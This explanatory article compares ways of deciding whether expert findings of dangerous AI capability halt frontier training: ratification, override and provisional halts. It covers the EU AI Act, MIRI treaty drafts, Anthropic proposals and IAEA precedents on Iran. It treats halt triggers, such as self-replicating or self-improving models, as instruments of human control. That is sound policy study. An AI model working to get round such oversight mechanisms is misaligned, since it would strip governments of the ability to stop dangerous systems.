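# Political ratification and override of expert findings that would halt AI training

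## Why separate the expert finding from the decision to halt

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would stop the training of new models when experts report that a dangerous capability has appeared. Political ratification and political override both give governments or legislatures a vote on such a report. Under ratification, the report has no effect until they vote for it, while under override it takes effect unless they vote it down.

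Suppose that nine states have agreed to stop the training of any AI model that can do most of the work of building a more capable successor without human help. They have appointed a technical panel to test models during training. The panel reports that a company's newest model has this ability, with six weeks left in its training run. The company disputes the tests, and the government of its home country fears that a rival abroad will catch up. The panel's members are confident but not certain. The decision whether to stop training could rest with the panel, whose members know the most about the model, or with ministers, who will have to answer for the consequences of a halt.

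### Triggers and findings

The line in this example is a halt trigger, a condition set in advance that should stop some or all AI training if it is met. The panel's report is an expert finding, a formal statement by a technical body that the condition does or does not hold. The states write the trigger before anyone knows whose model will meet it. The finding comes later, after the money has been spent, and concerns one company in one country, so it is likely to face more resistance than the trigger did.

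Training is the stage at which a developer's computers adjust a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Frontier training produces models at least as capable as any in existence. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues for stopping a catastrophically dangerous model at this stage rather than when people start to use it. Once the model exists, the authorities have to watch even small clusters of chips that could run it, which, according to the paper, is far more burdensome than never training it.

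The simplest trigger is a quantity of computation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed two thresholds, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, and they chose low thresholds because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count.

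Computation is only a stand-in for danger, though. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes a "pause button" for large training runs, treats computation as a key determinant of what a model can do, but the relation between the two changes over time. As Scher and colleagues note, better algorithms and data make models trained with the same amount of computation more capable from year to year, so a limit that was cautious when the states signed it may be lax a few years later.

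A trigger that names the capability itself avoids this problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives as examples an AI system that can copy itself without help, one that can do a large fraction of today's cognitive work, and one that can carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. However, Finke adds that nobody yet has a specification of such levels that would hold up against people trying to get around it.

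In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested a measure that lies somewhere between the two. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of OpenAI's figure falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which would serve as a halt trigger. Developers would stay within these limits until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

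An objection raised the same day shows why governments might want specialists to make the finding. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and companies divide words into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, uses many more tokens per word. Each token is then easier to predict, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. A minister could not tell this from the two figures alone. The companies hold much of the other evidence, and it takes skill to test a half-trained model or to notice that a test was too easy. A finding of "dangerous capability" therefore requires judgment as well as measurement.

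### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

The nine states could let the panel decide alone. Its finding would then be the order to stop, and ministers could change the outcome only by amending the agreement or replacing the panel.

Governments could also keep the decision entirely for themselves and use the panel as an adviser whose findings are not binding. Ministers would read its report alongside those of their economic and defence departments, then decide whether to halt the training run.

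States could also combine the two by having the panel make a finding and a political body vote on it. A political body here means one whose members answer to governments or voters, such as a council of states, a cabinet or a legislature. The states agree beforehand what a halt consists of, so the body votes on the finding and not the whole policy. Combined designs differ most in their default, which is what happens if the political body does nothing.

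In a ratification design (unrelated to treaty ratification), the finding has no effect until the political body votes for it, so training continues by default. In an override design, the finding takes effect unless the political body votes it down, so training halts by default. A provisional halt starts at once on the experts' authority and lapses on a set date unless the political body confirms it, so by default training stops temporarily and then resumes.

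The default decides the outcome when neither side can gather enough votes, or when the body does not meet in time. Suppose that each of the nine states has one vote and that any decision needs five. Four ministers support the halt, three oppose it and two abstain. The halt fails under ratification, because it has only four votes, but stands under override, because only three ministers voted to reject it. With a provisional halt of thirty days, the company stops on Monday and starts again a month later. If five ministers had supported the halt, or five had opposed it, all three rules would have led to the same outcome, though at different times.

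A higher voting requirement widens that gap. If six of nine votes are required, a majority of five cannot save the training run when the vote is on rejecting the finding, or stop it when the vote is on approving the finding.

An override design may give politicians a period to object before the finding takes effect, and training continues during that period. Such a rule stops training later than a provisional halt would, but the halt it produces does not expire by itself. In the example, six weeks of training remain, so with an eight-week objection period the training would finish before the halt began.

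Defaults can also decide the outcome where there is no vote. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a proposed American framework under which a government centre called CAISI would have to evaluate models before their release. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity. If understaffing made the centre miss a deadline, the effect would be the same as approving the model.

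### True and false findings

The panel may be right or wrong, and the political body may uphold its finding or reject it. That gives four outcomes when the panel has reported that the trigger has been reached:

| | Political body upholds the finding | Political body rejects the finding |
|---|---|---|
| **The finding is true** | Training stops, as the states intended | Error: training continues past the danger line |
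| **The finding is false** | Error: training stops, at full cost, for no reason | Training continues, and the politicians have corrected the experts |

Experts raise a false alarm when they find that the trigger has been reached and it has not. A vote lets politicians reject false alarms (the lower right cell), but it also lets them reject true findings (the upper right). Whether the vote helps depends on which they do more often, and on how the harm of halting needlessly compares with the harm of continuing to train after the trigger has been reached.

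The table also covers inaction. Under ratification, silence has the same effect as rejection, so the mistakes a body makes by failing to act fall in the top row. Under override, silence upholds the finding, so those mistakes fall in the bottom row. A state's preference between the two designs should depend partly on which mistakes it fears more.

The table omits missed dangers, in which the model has crossed the line but the panel fails to find that it has. Under any of the three designs, the politicians then have no call for a halt to vote on. Unless the political body can also order a halt on its own initiative, its vote is a check only on experts who are too alarmed.

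### The case for political control and the case against

A halt would impose large losses on people who did not choose the experts and cannot vote them out. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, acknowledge that their proposal would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and burden industry and financial markets. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Weighing such losses against a risk of catastrophe takes more than technical judgment. Finke, discussing a council of experts whose approval would be needed to loosen limits on training, expects that governments might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or might be more or less cautious than its members. Governments would see the approval requirement as a limit on their sovereignty and would be less likely to join.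 The same reasoning applies, probably with more force, to a council that can stop training, so some political control may be necessary to reach any agreement.

The first objection to a separate political decision is delay. In a June 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while policy, especially legislation, "moves very slowly". A council that needs seven weeks to meet cannot stop a training run that ends in six. The second objection is that those who would lose from a halt can put pressure on the politicians deciding it. They are few, know exactly what they stand to lose, and have access to ministers, while the halt protects everyone else, most of whom do not know that a vote is taking place. Pressure can also come from inside government. When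 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles.

### The position in December 2026

No binding international agreement gives any expert or political body the power to halt AI training. The closest things to such an agreement are talks and promises.

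The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Such a channel could carry a warning, but it gives neither side authority over the other's training runs. In November the two presidents reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

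In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, making commitments that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, but rejected a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits are still proposals. On December 2, in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) was still asking whether the companies, governments or an independent body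 would monitor compliance with them.

For now, AI companies make both the finding and the decision. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic did this without a request from an outside panel or a vote by any government.

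## Who finds and who decides in current AI laws and treaty drafts

Existing laws and drafts differ in who makes the expert finding, who votes on it, what happens without a vote, and how long the process takes. The European Union's AI Act, the only one discussed here that is in force, gives a panel of experts a formal way to raise an alarm, but the powers that follow mostly concern the supply of models rather than their training.

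### The European Union's alert procedure

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks) apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise its AI Office, which enforces these rules.

Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

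An alert only allows the Commission to investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from the company. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model after consulting the board, and may bring in outside experts, including members of the panel. Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk revealed by the tests, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026.

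Article 93 does not mention an order to stop training. The Commission might argue that a pause counts as a way of reducing risk, but a company would probably contest that in court.

The procedure resembles ratification, since the experts' alert has no effect until the Commission acts on it. The member states' board has no vote, but the commissioners answer to the European Parliament, which can dismiss them as a group. If the Commission does nothing, the model stays on the market, and Articles 90 to 93 set no deadline for responding to an alert.

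The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) had described the plan for the panel as one of two promising routes to a shared scientific view of AI. The panel's forty members write reports for governments to discuss. No halt trigger depends on those reports, so even a unanimous warning about a particular model would not oblige anyone to act.

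### The draft agreement between the United States and China

The draft by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, has the most detailed rules for stopping training. Article III sets up an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body tracks chips, reviews training runs and maintains the definitions the limits depend on. A Director-General heads it for a four-year term, renewable once.

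The Council appoints the Director-General and can recall them. Its own initiatives need consensus, so both member countries must agree. One country therefore could not dismiss a Director-General alone, but it could block a second term. A Director-General who wanted a second term would have a reason not to offend either government. Either country alone can also veto any decision of the technical body.

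The technical body's findings determine how a halt begins. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour in a particular training run, the body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order needs no vote and has no expiry date. Either country can veto it, so this is an override design in which one government can act alone.

Changing the general limits normally takes longer, and the draft is not entirely clear about what happens if the Council does not act. Article III has the technical body "propose" changes to definitions, which suggests that the Council must agree to them. In the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, the technical body updates most definitions itself, subject to a Council veto. If the two governments say nothing, a proposal fails if the Council must agree to it but takes effect if the Council only has a veto.

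The emergency rule is clearer. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the computation thresholds, the size at which a cluster of chips needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. A lowered threshold works as a provisional halt for every run above it, much like the emergency orders that some legislatures must confirm by a deadline.

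Scher and colleagues chose this structure so that the technical body could act quickly while the two leading AI powers kept control. They think no agreement could work without both countries, and that keeping the Council small makes the rules easier to change. They say the Council is modeled on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though that board is much larger and does not give each member a veto.

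Governments outside the Council would have no vote, though the Council may invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information. It may also admit new members, each with a veto. If each member had an independent 80% chance of approving a given emergency change, two members would both approve it 64% of the time, and five would all approve it only 33% of the time.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check the experts' reasoning. According to MIRI, the technical body may test new models to revise the thresholds and may share summaries of the results, but the details stay secret unless the Director-General considers their release necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

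### When China approves and the United States does not

Suppose both countries have signed the agreement and an American company is training a model. The company plans to use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit, and inspectors from both countries have approved the run.

Halfway through, the Director-General decides that better algorithms have made the limit too lax. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A run of about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP can therefore produce a model that would have needed 10^24 a year earlier. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the limit to 3 × 10^23. The American run has already used 4 × 10^23, so it has to stop.

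China votes to keep the new limit, but the United States does not. After thirty days the limit returns to 10^24, and the planned run is legal again. This happens whether American officials doubted the science, gave in to the company or failed to reach a decision in time. The new limit would also have lapsed if the United States had approved it and China had not.

The halt might not even last thirty days. The draft does not explicitly exempt emergency changes from each country's veto over the technical body's decisions, so the United States could argue that it may end the halt on 2 March.

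The restart is also uncertain. Article IV requires a government that discovers a run above the limits to halt it, and only the technical body can then allow it to resume. Scher and colleagues probably wrote this rule for illegal runs. If it also applied here, the Director-General could refuse in April to let the company resume, and the United States would have to veto that refusal as well.

China would have few ways to challenge the result. Amending the agreement requires consensus, and withdrawing from it twelve months' notice. Governments have five days to answer an inquiry in a dispute, but the Council, which includes the United States, may act as the arbitrator.

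China could, however, stop the company's next run. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval beforehand from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. A run therefore cannot start if the inspectors disagree, whereas a disagreement in the Council leaves the old limit in place and lets training continue. A government that failed to get a lower limit through the Council could enforce it anyway by telling its inspectors not to sign, and the other government could do the same. This makes the agreement stricter than the thirty-day rule suggests, but it also lets each country hold up its rival's companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

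### A council that decides by majority

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a similar text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The draft's Executive Council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected by all parties to the treaty. Each member has one vote and none has a veto.

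The Director-General has the same emergency power, and changes made under it again lapse after thirty days unless approved. The Council first seeks consensus. If it reaches none within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

American opposition would then count as only one vote against the new limit. If all fifteen members voted, eight could keep the limit in place. The Council needs ten members present to make a decision, so six votes would be enough if only ten attended. But if six opponents stayed away, the remaining nine members could not hold a valid vote, and the emergency limit would lapse.

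Exemptions are harder to obtain. Article IV of the website's draft allows them for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, if the Director-General considers the activity safe and two thirds of the Council (ten of its fifteen members) agree. An exemption can cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body grants exemptions itself and either country can veto them. Inaction by the Council would therefore block an exemption under the website's draft but not under theirs.

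The defaults are reversed for ordinary training runs. Under the website's draft, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, although the agency can extend that period as often as it likes. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, such a run cannot start without the inspectors' signatures.

The majority rule would stop the United States or China from using a single vote to protect its own companies. But either could also be outvoted on a technology it considers vital to its security, which makes both less likely to join. The version by Scher and colleagues is probably easier for the two governments to accept, but it lets each of them end a halt that the other wants.

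### Treaty drafts without a vote

Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional" treaty, under which a pause depends on the findings of experts from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the proposal's three authors work, said the pause would begin when these institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable.

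The institutes would set a computation threshold and periodically test models above it during development. They would need to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk, so the developer would bear much of the burden of proof. If the institutes found such a risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that development stopped. Scholefield and colleagues describe no vote by a political body and no deadline for enforcing the pause.

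Their proposal also has no rule for disagreements among the institutes. They note that only the institute in the developer's own country may be able to run tests that require deep access to a model and a security clearance, so the others would have to accept its results. For an American model, an American agency would therefore be mainly responsible for the finding. The government could not vote the finding down, but it could influence the agency by choosing its leaders and setting its budget.

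The limits of safety testing add to the difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such evidence would be valuable wherever politicians vote on the finding, but the training run could finish before the trial does.

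An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), specifies even less about how decisions would be made. It would ban developing AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. States would hold a conference at least once a year to review the limits, and each state would test an emergency plan for detecting and halting a dangerous training run. They would also negotiate the creation of an agency to adjust the limits. The articles on thresholds and review conferences contain no voting rule, so it is unclear whether the agency could lower a limit over states' objections. Until the agency existed, states might have to wait for the next conference to act on a warning.

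### Proposals in the United States

Until late 2026, American proposals focused on the release of models. In June, Amodei argued that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough". Axios reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went beyond current law and the bills then before Congress by calling for legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

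The full framework, which Anthropic (2026) published the same month, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and exceed a threshold for AI revenue or research spending. It offers lawmakers options. An unnamed "Agency" would read the reports of developers and their outside evaluators. The Agency could act if a report was missing or an evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

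One option would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, so the expert finding would come from the developer or an evaluator working with it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on the use of models already released. These measures do not include stopping a training run. Another option would require the agency to go to court. If a catastrophe was imminent, temporary measures could begin at once and end after a set period unless a court upheld them. This resembles the thirty-day rule of Scher and colleagues, except that a judge decides instead of a council and Anthropic does not specify the number of days. A court is not a political body in the sense used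 here, because judges should decide whether the agency has followed the law, not whether the benefits of a halt outweigh its harms.

The wording of such laws may also cause delays. The framework requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" within fifteen days. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a framework that uses the same phrase, pointed to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

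Amodei's first essay on "pacing", *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), made three proposals. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The three proposals do not identify a body that would order a company to slow down.

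Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the industry policing itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The second essay appeared on 30 November and is covered in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei still opposed a general pause, but he now wanted the government to be able to block individual training runs as well as releases if they posed an unacceptable risk. He proposed a "well-defined administrative process" to guard against arbitrary decisions. He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In the passages on these two powers, he assigns them to "the government" and "a qualified agency", which leaves open how far elected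 politicians would control them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. State as well as federal authorities could then have the power to halt a developer's training.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, responded the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland supported the power to block training, since the alternative was to trust the companies, but expected contested judgments under any procedure because the science of assessing risk is too immature. The group prefers to cap the computation companies may use for AI research. Officials could enforce such a cap without first proving that a particular model was dangerous, although someone would still have to set the limit.

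Lifland also estimated how long different measures would delay AI development. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improved model, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months. Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks while its research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thought this figure slightly too low. These numbers come from the group's model and are highly uncertain. If they are even roughly right, a vote to halt one training run would achieve little unless the halt also covered the research around it.

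Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about whether the United States can reduce the risk by itself. Lifland's group thinks many years of slower progress are necessary, far more than the American lead over China would allow. It therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, possibly modeled on the draft by Scher and colleagues.

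Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader halt in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026 and which has not become law. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November 2026 article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress would make the political decision once, by passing the law, rather than voting on each finding. Someone would still have to determine whether a system had a forbidden trait, and the new department is the obvious candidate. Its head would presumably belong to the president's cabinet, so its findings could be open to political pressure.

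The table below compares the designs. The draft by Scher and colleagues has two rows because it treats a single training run differently from a general limit.

| Design | Who makes the finding | Who votes | What happens without a vote | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The scientific panel raises the alert and the AI Office tests the model | The Commission decides; member states have no vote | The model stays on the market | No deadline for acting on an alert |
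| Scher and colleagues, pause of one run | The technical body | Nobody has to, but either country can veto the pause | Training stays paused | Immediate, with no expiry date |
| Scher and colleagues, emergency limit | The Director-General | The United States and China, who must both approve | The old limit returns | Immediate, but lapses after 30 days |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emergency limit | The Director-General | A majority of a fifteen-seat council | The old limit returns | Immediate, but lapses after 30 days; the council votes if it has no consensus after 24 hours |
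| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Nobody | States must enforce the pause | No deadline |
| Miotti | A future agency | No voting rule | The limit stays as it is | Review at least once a year |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | The developer or an outside evaluator | Under one option, a court rules on a case from an unnamed agency | Deployment continues | Temporary measures end after an unspecified period |
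| Amodei, November 2026 | Government agencies or testers they license | "The government", through an administrative process | Training continues, but the waiting period still applies | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which "a qualified agency" may extend |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Presumably the new department | Congress, once, when it passes the law | The ban stays in force | No further vote on each finding |

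## Halts that need a yes vote: the IAEA Board of Governors

Most of these AI designs are only proposals, but governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors have voted on experts' findings about nuclear programmes since 1991. The Board is the model for Scher and colleagues' Executive Council. Its procedure is a form of ratification in which inspectors report that a state has broken its nuclear commitments and the Board votes on whether to act.

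The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, include inspections, seals, cameras and records of a country's uranium and plutonium. States without nuclear weapons must accept them when they join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A state that breaks its safeguards agreement, for example by hiding uranium, is in "non-compliance".

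### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the staff. The Director General must pass the report to the Board, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the accused state to remedy it at once and must also report it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

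If the state does not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for the return of material and equipment. A state that has built its own plants would lose little. Serious pressure has to come from the Security Council, which can authorise military force or impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto either.

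The outgoing Board gives some seats to the states most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide and in their regions. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22 members for two years. An accused state may sit on the Board, as Iraq did in 1991.

Each member has one vote. Two thirds of the Board (24 members) must attend, and both a finding of non-compliance and a referral to the Security Council need a majority of those "present and voting". The Statute does not define that phrase, but international bodies normally leave abstentions out of the count. If all 35 members attend and 11 abstain, 13 votes are enough to pass a resolution, whereas a majority of the whole Board would be 18. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, which was one vote short of a majority of the whole Board. A government that abstains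 to avoid offending either side therefore makes a finding easier to reach.

A state that owes the IAEA at least two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the General Conference accepts that it could not pay.

### Discretion at each step

When inspectors find a breach, somebody decides at each step whether the matter goes further towards the Security Council. Article XII.C reads as if referral would be automatic, but Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, shows that no case has worked that way.

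Inspectors and their managers first decide whether to report a problem to their superiors. They find many small mismatches in nuclear accounts, most with innocent causes such as broken equipment, and try to settle them with the plant's operator or the national authorities. In the early 1990s, inspectors in North Korea found an amount of nuclear material that differed from the declared amount by 60 grams. The IAEA's threshold for a "discrepancy" was 100 grams, so a strict numerical trigger would have missed the case. After some debate, the staff told the Director General anyway, because North Korea had been evasive and they suspected it was hiding more.

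The Director General can then approach the government privately, brief the Board orally or send it a written report. The Director General can also choose the wording. In 2003 the IAEA's lawyers concluded that the Director General did not have to use the term "non-compliance", and the staff have avoided it in their reports on later cases. Sometimes the prospect of a report is enough to make a government soften its position. When Egypt accused the IAEA of incompetence over a finding of uranium particles, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, threatened to give the Board a full account of Egypt's own failings. Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

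The Board's discretion comes partly from a conflict between two texts. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council. Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreements that NPT members sign, it "may" do so if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Article 19 also lowers the standard of proof, because the Board can report a state when inspectors cannot rule out a diversion, without having to show that the state is building a bomb.

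States have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The Board also prefers consensus to voting, which lets reluctant members slow it down. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, points out that the Statute sets no time limit for reporting a finding to the Security Council. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he reads Article XII.C as five steps and treats the finding and the report to the Council as separate ones. The Board can therefore find a state in non-compliance and postpone the report.

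The Security Council has the most freedom. It may ignore the Board's report, issue a statement, make demands or impose sanctions. The Board quickly found North Korea in non-compliance in 1993, and reported it to the Council again in February 2003, after North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT. The Council could not agree on what to do. According to Findlay, it imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

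### Iran from 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei first tried quiet diplomacy and inspections. Iran admitted that Natanz was a plant for enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or, if continued longer, material for a bomb. ElBaradei's first written report, in June 2003, listed "failures" to declare material and activities. His third, in November, described years of concealment and "breaches" of Iran's obligations.

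The United States wanted ElBaradei to write "non-compliance", which would have made a referral hard to avoid. According to Findlay, ElBaradei explained that he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. He also feared that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had just done, if the Board pressed it too hard. Critics, including Australia's delegation, thought that he had let politics into a technical judgment. Findlay suggests instead that the staff, by describing only the facts, stayed out of a dispute that others would have seen as political.

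Meanwhile, France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran, which agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, considers these promises the main reason the Board did not report Iran that November. Under a second deal, in November 2004, Iran renewed the suspension on condition that the three European governments would not support a referral. By not voting to report Iran, the Board helped obtain a partial and temporary halt to enrichment.

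The deal collapsed in 2005, after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election and his government resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. The three European governments proposed a referral to the Security Council, but Russia and China objected, so the Europeans settled for a finding of non-compliance. The Board adopted it on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela opposed and 12 members abstaining.

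In November the Board waited again, this time because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing IAEA seals from its enrichment equipment. On 4 February, 133 days after the finding, the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and five members abstained.

Iran responded by ending the wider inspections it had accepted in 2003. In July 2006, almost four years after the first public allegations, the Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment within a month. Iran did not obey, and the Council imposed sanctions in December. This is the closest the procedure has come to halting a technology.

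### Iran in 2025 and 2026

A deal in 2015 suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. Inspectors also wanted to know why they had found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate (IAEA, 2025).

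In the last of the five, the Board asked Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. According to the summary in Jones (2025), *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, three of the four sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

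Twelve days later, on 12 June, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions and two members not voting. It found separately that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council. Iran said it would open another enrichment site and install better centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Fordow plant.

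Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the vote, and the United States later joined. The vote did not necessarily cause the attacks. The day before the vote, the US State Department had announced it was withdrawing non-essential staff from the region. President Trump had also warned that Israel or the United States might strike if negotiations failed.

The attacks lasted until 24 June. According to Grossi's September report to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks started and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. By early September inspectors had returned only to the power plant at Bushehr.

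The inspectors therefore could not check the material that worried them most, about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Weapons generally need about 90%, and Grossi has said this stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA normally verifies such material about once a month.

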